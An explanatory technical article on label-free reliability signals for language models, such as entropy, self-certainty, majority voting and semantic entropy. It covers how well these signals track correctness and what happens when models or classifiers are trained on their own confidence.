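# Can a model be trained on a label-free signal of its own reliability?

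## What is a label-free reliability signal, and what does training on one involve?

A label-free reliability signal is a number, computed from a model's outputs or probabilities without any correct answers, that indicates how likely the model is to be right. Common examples are the probability a language model gives to the words it produces and the share of repeated attempts at a question that end in the same answer. Such numbers help people judge a model when no answer key exists. They can also be used in training, where the model is rewarded for being confident or giving consistent answers instead of for being right. The motive is largely cost. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, point out that labelling at scale is expensive and that reliable labels become hard to get once models match human experts in a field. (RLVR is reinforcement learning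 with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a reference.) Training on the signal may make the model worse, and it may also make the signal useless for judging the model afterwards.

Suppose a language model answers the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" sixteen times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and its final answers are 24 nine times, 18 four times, 12 twice and 20 once. The gold label, or reference answer, is 24. The majority vote is the most frequent final answer, also 24. The agreement rate is the share of samples that match the majority vote, 9/16 or about 56%. Neither calculation needs the gold label. But if the model had answered 18 nine times and 24 four times, the agreement rate would still have been 56%, even though the majority vote would have been wrong.

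### Signals from token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position $t$, it assigns a probability $p_t(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$. Several label-free reliability signals use only these probabilities.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

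Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so training methods use negative entropy, averaged over the $T$ tokens of a response, as the reward.

Sequence probability depends only on the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that the model actually produced in reply to a question $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$$

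The product of the token probabilities shrinks as a response gets longer. At a steady 0.9 per token, a 50-token response has a probability of about 0.005 and a 200-token response about 7 in ten billion, even though the model was equally sure at every step. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities. He et al. list this average as "trajectory-level entropy", and perplexity, a standard measure for language models, is the exponential of its negative. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) write in *Semantic Uncertainty* that averaging has worked in practice but has little theory behind it. Averaging amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

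Self-certainty comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It measures how far each $p_t$ lies from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability $1/|V|$. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how much one probability distribution differs from another:

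$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(v)\big)$$

He and colleagues call minimising entropy "functionally similar" to maximising self-certainty, but the two measures can rank the same predictions in opposite orders. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08, in natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001 and 0.0001 give an entropy of 0.70 and a self-certainty of 3.57. The second prediction has higher entropy because nearly all the probability is split between two tokens. It also has higher self-certainty, because that measure weights every token in the vocabulary equally and the other two tokens are extremely unlikely.

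*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) expresses four rewards of this kind in one form, $f\big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t g(p_t, y_t)\big)$, where $g$ scores each position in the response and $f$ transforms the average score. The methods differ in their choice of $g$ and $f$.

### Signals from agreement

Majority voting requires no access to probabilities, only final answers that a program can extract and compare. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a reward for training on test questions without their labels (the name stands for test-time reinforcement learning). If $\mathrm{maj}(x)$ is the most frequent answer to question $x$, the reward is

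$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer of } y \text{ equals } \mathrm{maj}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the divisor example the nine responses ending in 24 get 1 and the other seven get 0.

String comparison breaks down in free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, deals with this in three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning into clusters, and compute the entropy over clusters instead of over strings. With $p(c \mid x)$ as the summed probability of all answers in cluster $c$,

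$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Their worked example asks for the capital of France. If "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over both strings and meanings. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings stays at 0.94, but the semantic entropy drops to 0.33. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token-level uncertainty mixes doubt about what to say with doubt about how to phrase it.

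To cluster answers by meaning, Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, and grouped two answers only if each implied the other. They checked the classifier against 300 generations labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups answers by their distance in an embedding space, a numerical representation in which similar texts lie close together. One training method in He and colleagues' table sets the reward for each response to the share of samples in its cluster. This is a graded version of the vote. In the divisor example, a response of 24 would get 9/16 and the lone 20 would get 1/16.

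Another approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from a model, asked the same model whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". This score, P(True), improved when the model saw several of its own samples before judging one. P(True) isn't always strictly label-free. It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples from the same test, which contain a few gold labels, and less well calibrated without them. Their companion score P(IK), for "I know", isn't label-free because it comes from a classifier they trained on gold labels.

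Agreement can also run between different models. He and colleagues give the formula of one such scheme, in which several models each answer $K$ times. If $c_n(a)$ is the number of times model $n$ gives answer $a$, the winning answer is

$$\arg\max_a \sum_n w_n\, c_n(a), \qquad w_n = \max_{a'} c_n(a')$$

so that a model which repeats itself more gets a heavier vote. Suppose three models answer eight times each. One gives 18 every time, and the other two each give 24 five times and 12 three times. A plain count elects 24 by ten votes to eight. The weighted count elects 18, by 64 to 50. One unanimous model outvotes two hesitant ones, which is sensible only if unanimity goes with being right.

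### Judging a model, and changing it

Estimating reliability does not change the model. A user might accept answers with high agreement and pass the rest to a person, or average the signal over a set of unlabelled questions to estimate the model's accuracy on them. Another common use is to pick one of several responses. Kang and colleagues rank $N$ responses by self-certainty, give the response at rank $r$ a weight of $(N - r + 1)^p$, and add up the weights behind each final answer. Setting $p = 0$ gives ordinary majority voting, and a very large $p$ selects the most confident response's answer. They combined voting with confidence because a few responses with spuriously high scores can otherwise decide the outcome. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) also uses self-certainty for selection, without training. A misleading score in this setting causes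 one bad choice but does not change the model or what later scores mean.

Training on the signal changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. The simpler method is pseudo-label fine-tuning. The researcher samples several responses per question, treats the majority answer as correct (the pseudo-label), discards the responses that disagree, and trains the model to make every token of the remaining responses more probable. In the divisor example, nine responses are kept and seven are discarded. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that earlier work of this kind typically stopped after one or a few rounds, so the labels came from the starting model and did not change as the model learned.

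Reinforcement learning repeats the sampling and the voting all the way through. The model, which this literature calls the policy, has parameters $\theta$, and a policy-gradient method moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable. The advantage $A(y)$ sets the sign and size of the step in that direction. In its basic form, the advantage is the reward of $y$ minus the average reward for that question. Many experiments with label-free rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO works as follows.

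1. Sample a group of responses to one question from the current model.
2. Give each response $i$ a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if it matches the group's majority vote and 0 if not.
3. Convert rewards to advantages: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}) / \text{standard deviation}$, both taken within the group.
4. Raise the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lower it for the others, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive for very large moves in one update.
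5. Go back to step 1 with the changed model.

Only step 2 differs from training with gold labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a response's advantage depends only on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt. When a majority vote among those responses also decides the reward, the advantages depend on how the vote splits. If sixteen responses split nine to seven, each majority response gets an advantage of +0.88 and each of the others gets −1.13. If they split fifteen to one, the fifteen get +0.26 each and the dissenter gets −3.87, the heaviest penalty under any split, even if its answer is correct. If all sixteen agree, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question provides no training signal.

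Most descriptions of the method add a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the model to drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before training:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and in practice it is small. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and Shafayat and colleagues 0.001, while the default runs of He and colleagues have no such term. In the divisor question, moving all probability onto the majority answer, which starts at 9/16, raises the expected reward by 0.44. The resulting divergence is $\ln(16/9)$, or 0.58, so at $\beta = 0.04$ the penalty is only about 0.02. The gain would exceed the penalty by just as much if the majority answer were wrong. At $\beta = 1$, the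 penalty would be 0.58, more than the gain. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so the exact figures shift.) In the iterative version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* also resets the reference to the current model at the start of each iteration.

Entropy, self-certainty, P(True) and the majority vote are all computed from the model being trained, whereas a gold label is fixed and training cannot change it. These signals can rise because more answers are correct, or because the model has become more uniform and more confident in answers that are no better than before, and the reward is the same in both cases. Shafayat and colleagues describe the self-generated reward as only a proxy for correctness, and they observe that a model which gave one identical response to every question would earn the maximum. Pooling votes from several models reduces the signal's dependence on the model being trained but does not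 remove it, as long as that model is among the voters. Any evidence that the signal tracks correctness comes from the model before training, and it may not hold as updates change the model.

### What "degrading the model" can mean

Lower accuracy is the obvious sense, but accuracy has several measures. With $k$ samples per question, avg@k is the mean accuracy of the samples, maj@k the accuracy of the majority answer, and pass@k the share of questions with at least one right sample. Two further measures concern the training signal itself. Label accuracy is the share of pseudo-labels that match the gold labels, and reward accuracy is the share of responses whose label-free reward equals the reward a gold label would give. For the divisor question, where 24 is right, they come out like this:

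| Final answers in 16 samples | Agreement rate | avg@16 | maj@16 | pass@16 | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 nine times, 18 four, 12 twice, 20 once | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 nine times, 24 four, 12 twice, 20 once | 56% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 19% |
| 18 sixteen times | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 19% in the middle row comes from the responses 12, 12 and 20, which are wrong and correctly get zero, even though the majority answer is also wrong. Between the middle row and the bottom one, the model loses its last correct answers and agreement reaches its maximum. maj@16 doesn't change, so a researcher who tracked only that number would not see that the model had got worse.

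The second-to-last column is a rough measure of variety, which matters because a model that never produces the right answer gives later training nothing to reinforce. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning with a reward model based on gold labels raised maj@k on two sets of maths problems but left pass@k unchanged. The paper interprets this to mean that the model produced correct answers more dependably but did not gain fundamental capability. Since pass@k can stay flat even when training uses labels, a flat result after label-free training does not by itself show a harm specific to missing labels, though a fall would be stronger evidence of one.

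The names of reported metrics can be misleading. In their main results, Zuo and colleagues report "pass@1" for most models as the mean over sixteen samples, which is the same as avg@16. In other experiments, they use a single response, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. He and colleagues report avg@32.

A model's confidence can also become a worse guide to whether it is right without its accuracy falling. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are correct. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which they compute by sorting predictions into ten bins of equal size and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured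 by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other. A model with 60% confidence in everything and 60% accuracy is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A model with 99% confidence in its right answers and 98% in its wrong ones discriminates perfectly, but it is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, and that a temperature adjustment, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by one common factor, largely fixed this on several tests. But rescaling scores doesn't change their order, so it can't restore lost discrimination. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, combines both properties,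 so a change in the score may not show which of them has changed.

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so training on one task can worsen its performance on another. To check for this, Zuo and colleagues trained on one benchmark at a time and tested on the others, and Shafayat and colleagues kept three competition sets out of training. Those tests were largely or wholly mathematical, so they don't show what happened to other abilities, such as translation or factual recall.

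## How well do these signals track correctness before they are trained on?

Label-free signals usually carry some information about correctness before a model is trained on them. Whether they carry enough depends on the use. To estimate a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, a signal only has to be right on average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. To flag individual answers, it has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

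### Estimating accuracy over a dataset

Most of the work on whole datasets concerns image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice, changing only random details such as the starting values of the parameters, and counted how often the two copies gave different labels to new, unlabelled images. This disagreement rate came close to the test error, the share of images that a single copy gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, copies with different starting values had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. When the copies also learned from separate sets of images, the average error was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%.

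There is no obvious reason for the disagreement rate to match the error rate. If both copies made exactly the same mistakes, they would never disagree, however high the error. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates match on average if the ensemble of all networks that the training procedure could produce is calibrated on the new data. With two classes, calibration means that among the images that a share $q$ of the networks label "cat", a share $q$ are cats.

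Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled photographs of cats and dogs. On 600 of them every network gives the same label, and on each of the other 400, 80% of the networks answer "cat". Two networks picked at random disagree on each of those 400 with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, so on average they disagree on 128 photographs, or 12.8% of the set. If the ensemble is calibrated, the 600 unanimous labels are all correct and 320 of the other 400 photographs show cats. A single network then mislabels on average 20% of the 320 cats and 80% of the 80 dogs, which is 64 of each, so its error is also 12.8%.

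Now suppose that only 240 of the 400 are cats. The disagreement rate doesn't depend on the true labels, so it stays at 12.8%. But a single network now mislabels 48 cats and 128 dogs, an error of 17.6%. For photographs where a share $q$ of the networks answer "cat" and a share $p$ are cats, the estimate is off by

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (q - p)(2q - 1)$$

When all networks answer "cat", $q = 1$ and the gap is $1 - p$, the entire error rate on those photographs. If 60 of the 600 unanimous labels were wrong, the estimate would miss all 60.

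Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. They show that the expected disagreement rate is the error computed from the ensemble's own probabilities. In one of their examples, class A is correct with probability 0.7, but the model gives it a probability of 0.2. If the model samples its answers from its probabilities, its accuracy is 0.38, but the accuracy computed from those probabilities alone is 0.68. To trust the estimate on a new dataset, a researcher would have to check calibration there, which takes gold labels that could be used to measure accuracy directly.

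Jiang and colleagues concede this, though they think it may be safe to assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested an ensemble of 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on familiar data, and was worse still on a dataset with the same classes but partly different images. They also found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration theory doesn't explain. Their objection therefore weakens the theoretical guarantee of calibration more than the observed link between disagreement and error.

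A different estimate uses the confidence of one network. Simply averaging that confidence works poorly, because networks are seldom calibrated on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled examples of the original data. Say it is 85%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 15% of those examples fall below.
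3. Count the share of new, unlabelled examples below the same threshold. If it is 27%, the estimated accuracy is 73%.

The table compares this method with several others by the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after a temperature adjustment on the original data.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
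| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural changes | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method gives the smallest error in every row, but its estimates are still off by 11 to 18 points when the new images show subtypes absent from training. An accuracy estimate is most useful on data like these, where nobody knows how well the model will do.

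Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of change in the data. Suppose a classifier labels a patient "ill" whenever a scan shows a shadow. In the original data, half the patients are ill, and a shadow appears in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In a new batch of unlabelled scans, the share with shadows rises from 60% to 78%. Illness may have become more common, affecting 80% of patients, while shadows are as frequent among the ill and among the healthy as before. Accuracy is then 86%. Alternatively, the mix of scans may have changed, while patients with shadows and patients without them are each as likely to be ill as before. Accuracy is then about 78%. The unlabelled scans are the same in both cases, so choosing between the two explanations requires an assumption about the type of change.

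Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern that comes with a partial check on its own assumption. They took a large collection of networks and measured how often each pair agreed on the original data and on the new data. On six of their eight main datasets, these points fell almost exactly on a straight line, after a transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The accuracies of the individual networks fell on nearly the same line:

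$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{original}}) + b$$

Agreement gives the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ without labels from the new data. The formula then estimates accuracy on the new data from the labelled accuracy on the original data. A refined version was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on datasets where the line held, and by about 5 points on images of cancer tissue and wildlife photographs, where the line didn't hold. If agreement doesn't form a line, the user knows the estimate may be unreliable, a warning the other methods don't provide.

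But Baek and colleagues observed across more than 20 benchmarks, and did not prove, that when agreement follows a line, accuracy does too. The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for older types of classifier. The result of Garg and colleagues also applies here. If the correct labels changed but the images didn't, accuracy would fall while every agreement figure stayed the same.

### Flagging individual answers

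Jiang and colleagues point out that even where total disagreement matches total error, many individual images have more disagreement than error and many others have less. These differences cancel out in the total, so a matching total doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct. For individual answers, the usual measure is AUROC, which is how well a signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, with 0.5 being chance.

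Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result for language models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers per question from models of the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and maths word problems. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on gold labels. The classifier did even worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions, because it had learned patterns specific to its training dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it isn't trained on labels.

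Plain agreement among samples, which many papers call self-consistency, also did well on earlier models. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) compared it with perplexity and stated confidence, a number the model gives when asked how sure it is. On every dataset, agreement had the highest AUROC for both models tested. On a set of school maths problems, perplexity scored 0.694 and stated confidence scored 0.636 for one of the models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a similar order on one of its datasets, with 0.806 for semantic entropy, 0.692 for sequence probability and 0.573 for stated confidence.

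On more recent models this order partly reverses. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gives these AUROC values:

| Signal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5 397B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.785 | 0.809 | 0.814 | 0.851 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.810 | 0.734 | 0.786 | 0.749 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.727 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| P(True) | 0.697 | – | 0.705 | – |

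Agreement leads on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stated confidence leads on the other three models, by ten points on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stated confidence does less well on mathematics in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), with AUROCs of only 0.638 for GPT-5 mini, 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it can't be called the better signal in general. Both papers use these signals as baselines for their own methods, which gave little reason to tune them, but the gap between 0.851 and 0.584 is too wide for tuning alone to explain. The papers also tested different models on different questions, and the figures can't show which difference matters more.

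Calibration varies at least as much. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports expected calibration errors from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a human tester did better than all the models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was far from their actual accuracy. Such confidence is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but averaging it can give a very inaccurate estimate of accuracy.

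### Confident errors

Semantic entropy detects one kind of error, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, so another sample would probably come out differently. They write that their method doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data repeat a common misconception. If a model gives the same false answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model had given the right answer ten times.

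Models can also make consistent errors on questions they have the knowledge to answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents false answers to such questions with high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of false answers to questions of this kind came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure.

A signal can have a respectable AUROC and still miss errors like these. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, all with high agreement. Of the 40 wrong answers, 28 have low agreement and 12 have the same high agreement as the right ones. The signal ranks every right answer above the 28 and ties it with the 12. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. A user who accepts only high-agreement answers gets 72 of them, 12 of which are wrong. A stricter threshold can't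 remove those 12 without removing right answers at the same rate.

On hard questions, consistent errors can be the most common kind. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small language models on difficult science problems. On most of the problems, a majority vote over 64 samples was right less often than a single sample. This happens whenever a wrong answer is the most likely one, as when 18 outvoted 24 in the divisor example. The paper also found that neither the agreement among a few samples nor their token entropy could predict which problems voting would help with.

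This problem seems worse in newer models that reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in several models without changing their parameters, and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical when reasoning was on. This may partly explain why agreement tracks correctness less well than stated confidence does on recent models, although neither Althoubi nor *Confidence Comes from Experience* tests that explanation.

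Weighting the votes by confidence, as some of the selection methods do, didn't help. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat plain majority voting after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Agreement can also be a worse guide to correctness in a more capable model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from each of three Claude models on 48 graduate-level science questions. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, had an average agreement of 94%, but its majority answer was right on only 58% of the questions. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 63% right, and its agreement correlated with correctness at 0.74, against 0.44 for Opus. The paper calls this check exploratory, and with 48 questions, the difference in accuracy between the two models is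 two or three answers. But the gap between Opus's 94% agreement and 58% accuracy is much too large to be due to chance.

### Different models, same mistake

If one model's samples repeat its errors, asking other models can help, but only to the extent that their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

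Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. Choosing better models for a panel may therefore make the panel less diverse.

In the same paper, the researchers tested how this affects accuracy estimates by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The key marked shared mistakes as correct, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, most of all those from the same provider. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever the key was wrong.

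Measurements on newer models and other tasks point the same way:

- On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Nor could a user have picked out the best single model without gold labels.
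- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked language models which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two Gemini models. Between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model that anyone can download), the correlation was only 0.07.
- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that comes from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.
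- Four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no items about the world's writing systems in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026). A rule that trusted unanimous answers would have accepted all 172.

Correlations like these sharply reduce what a panel is worth. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

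$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The six leading models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average correlation of 0.44, so together they count for about 1.9 independent judges. Average correlation can still understate the risk that all the models fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models, and all 15 failed on 16 of 480 questions in a mixed set and 6 of 200 in a harder one, about 3% of each. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted far fewer of these shared failures. The counts are small, but no voting rule can select the correct answer to a question if none of the models gives it.

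Some of the shared error may come from the tests themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how tempting each wrong option is, so random choice is too low a baseline. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, but little of it remained when one small model was excluded.

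These criticisms matter for understanding why models fail together or whether they have the same gaps in knowledge. They matter less for using agreement as a signal, because a tempting wrong option produces false agreement whether its appeal comes from the training data or the wording of the question.

### What "reliable" can mean

An AUROC of 0.79 describes one signal, tested with one model on one set of questions. Adding easy questions that the model answers confidently and correctly can raise the AUROC without making the signal any better at separating right from wrong answers on the hard ones. Moving to a new subject can lower it, and detecting the drop would require gold labels from that subject.

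The correlation between a signal and correctness can reverse without any change in the model's parameters. In one of Althoubi's comparisons, a higher log-probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Training on a signal changes the model more than turning reasoning on does. A correlation measured before training can justify using the signal to judge that model on similar questions, but it doesn't by itself justify training on the signal.

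## What happened when classifiers were trained on their own confidence?

Researchers trained classifiers on their own predictions long before anyone tried it with language models. They reported large gains in accuracy, but also that some runs left the classifier worse than it started, sometimes giving every input the same label.

### Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation

Self-training means fitting a model to predictions that it, or an earlier model, made on unlabelled examples. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites Yarowsky (1995) as an early case. Lee (2013) first trained a neural network on labelled examples, then used its predictions on unlabelled ones as pseudo-labels. Many later methods keep only predictions above a confidence threshold. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) proposed entropy minimisation, which changes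 the model's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions, without a separate labelling step. In some settings, this is equivalent to pseudo-labelling with labels that change at every training step.

With two classes, it is easy to see what lowering the entropy does. Let $z$ be the classifier's score for "cat" against "dog" (the log-odds), so that $z = 0$ means 50% each, and let $p$ be the probability of "cat". Then

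$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy pushes $z$ further from zero on whichever side it already lies. If the classifier labels a photograph "cat", it becomes more confident in that label, whether or not the photograph shows a cat. A small step on that photograph's score alone never changes its label. Labels change because the classifier uses the same parameters for every photograph, so a step that makes it surer of one also moves the scores of others.

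Whether those side effects help depends on how the data are spread out. Entropy is highest near the boundary between labels, so lowering the average entropy tends to move the boundary to where there are few examples. This helps if each class forms a dense clump and the true boundary passes through the sparse region between them, a condition researchers call the cluster assumption. If the initial boundary cuts off a small edge of the dog clump, it can move into the gap, and the classifier then labels those dogs correctly. But if most of the dog clump starts on the cat side, the boundary can instead move past the far end of the clump, and the classifier then labels every dog as a cat.

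### Confirmation bias

Suppose a classifier is trained on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, whenever their confidence is above 0.8, and it labels a photograph of a truck "car" with confidence 0.82. Training on that label might raise the confidence to 0.95, so the photograph clears the threshold by a wider margin in the next round. Photographs of similar trucks that the classifier had labeled "car" at 0.75 may now pass too. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels "confirmation bias".

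They measured it on CIFAR-10, with correct labels for only 500 or 4,000 images. They trained a network on those images for ten passes, then used its own probabilities as pseudo-labels for the remaining images, updating them after every pass. As remedies, they tried including at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100 and using mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion and so discourages extreme confidence. The table gives the share of wrong predictions on held-out images.

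| Method | 500 gold labels | 4,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Networks trained only on the labelled images had error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have raised the error rate when the starting network was weaker and lowered it when the network was stronger. The comparison is rough, because the label-only networks were trained with some extra aids and tested on a different set of images.

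With 500 labels, a batch of 100 images would normally contain about one labelled image, too few to outweigh the wrong pseudo-labels. Including 16 labelled images per batch gave the network a steady supply of labels that its mistakes couldn't alter, but at 64 per batch the error rose again to 19.4%. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels, and that additional pseudo-labels help more when they come early in training.

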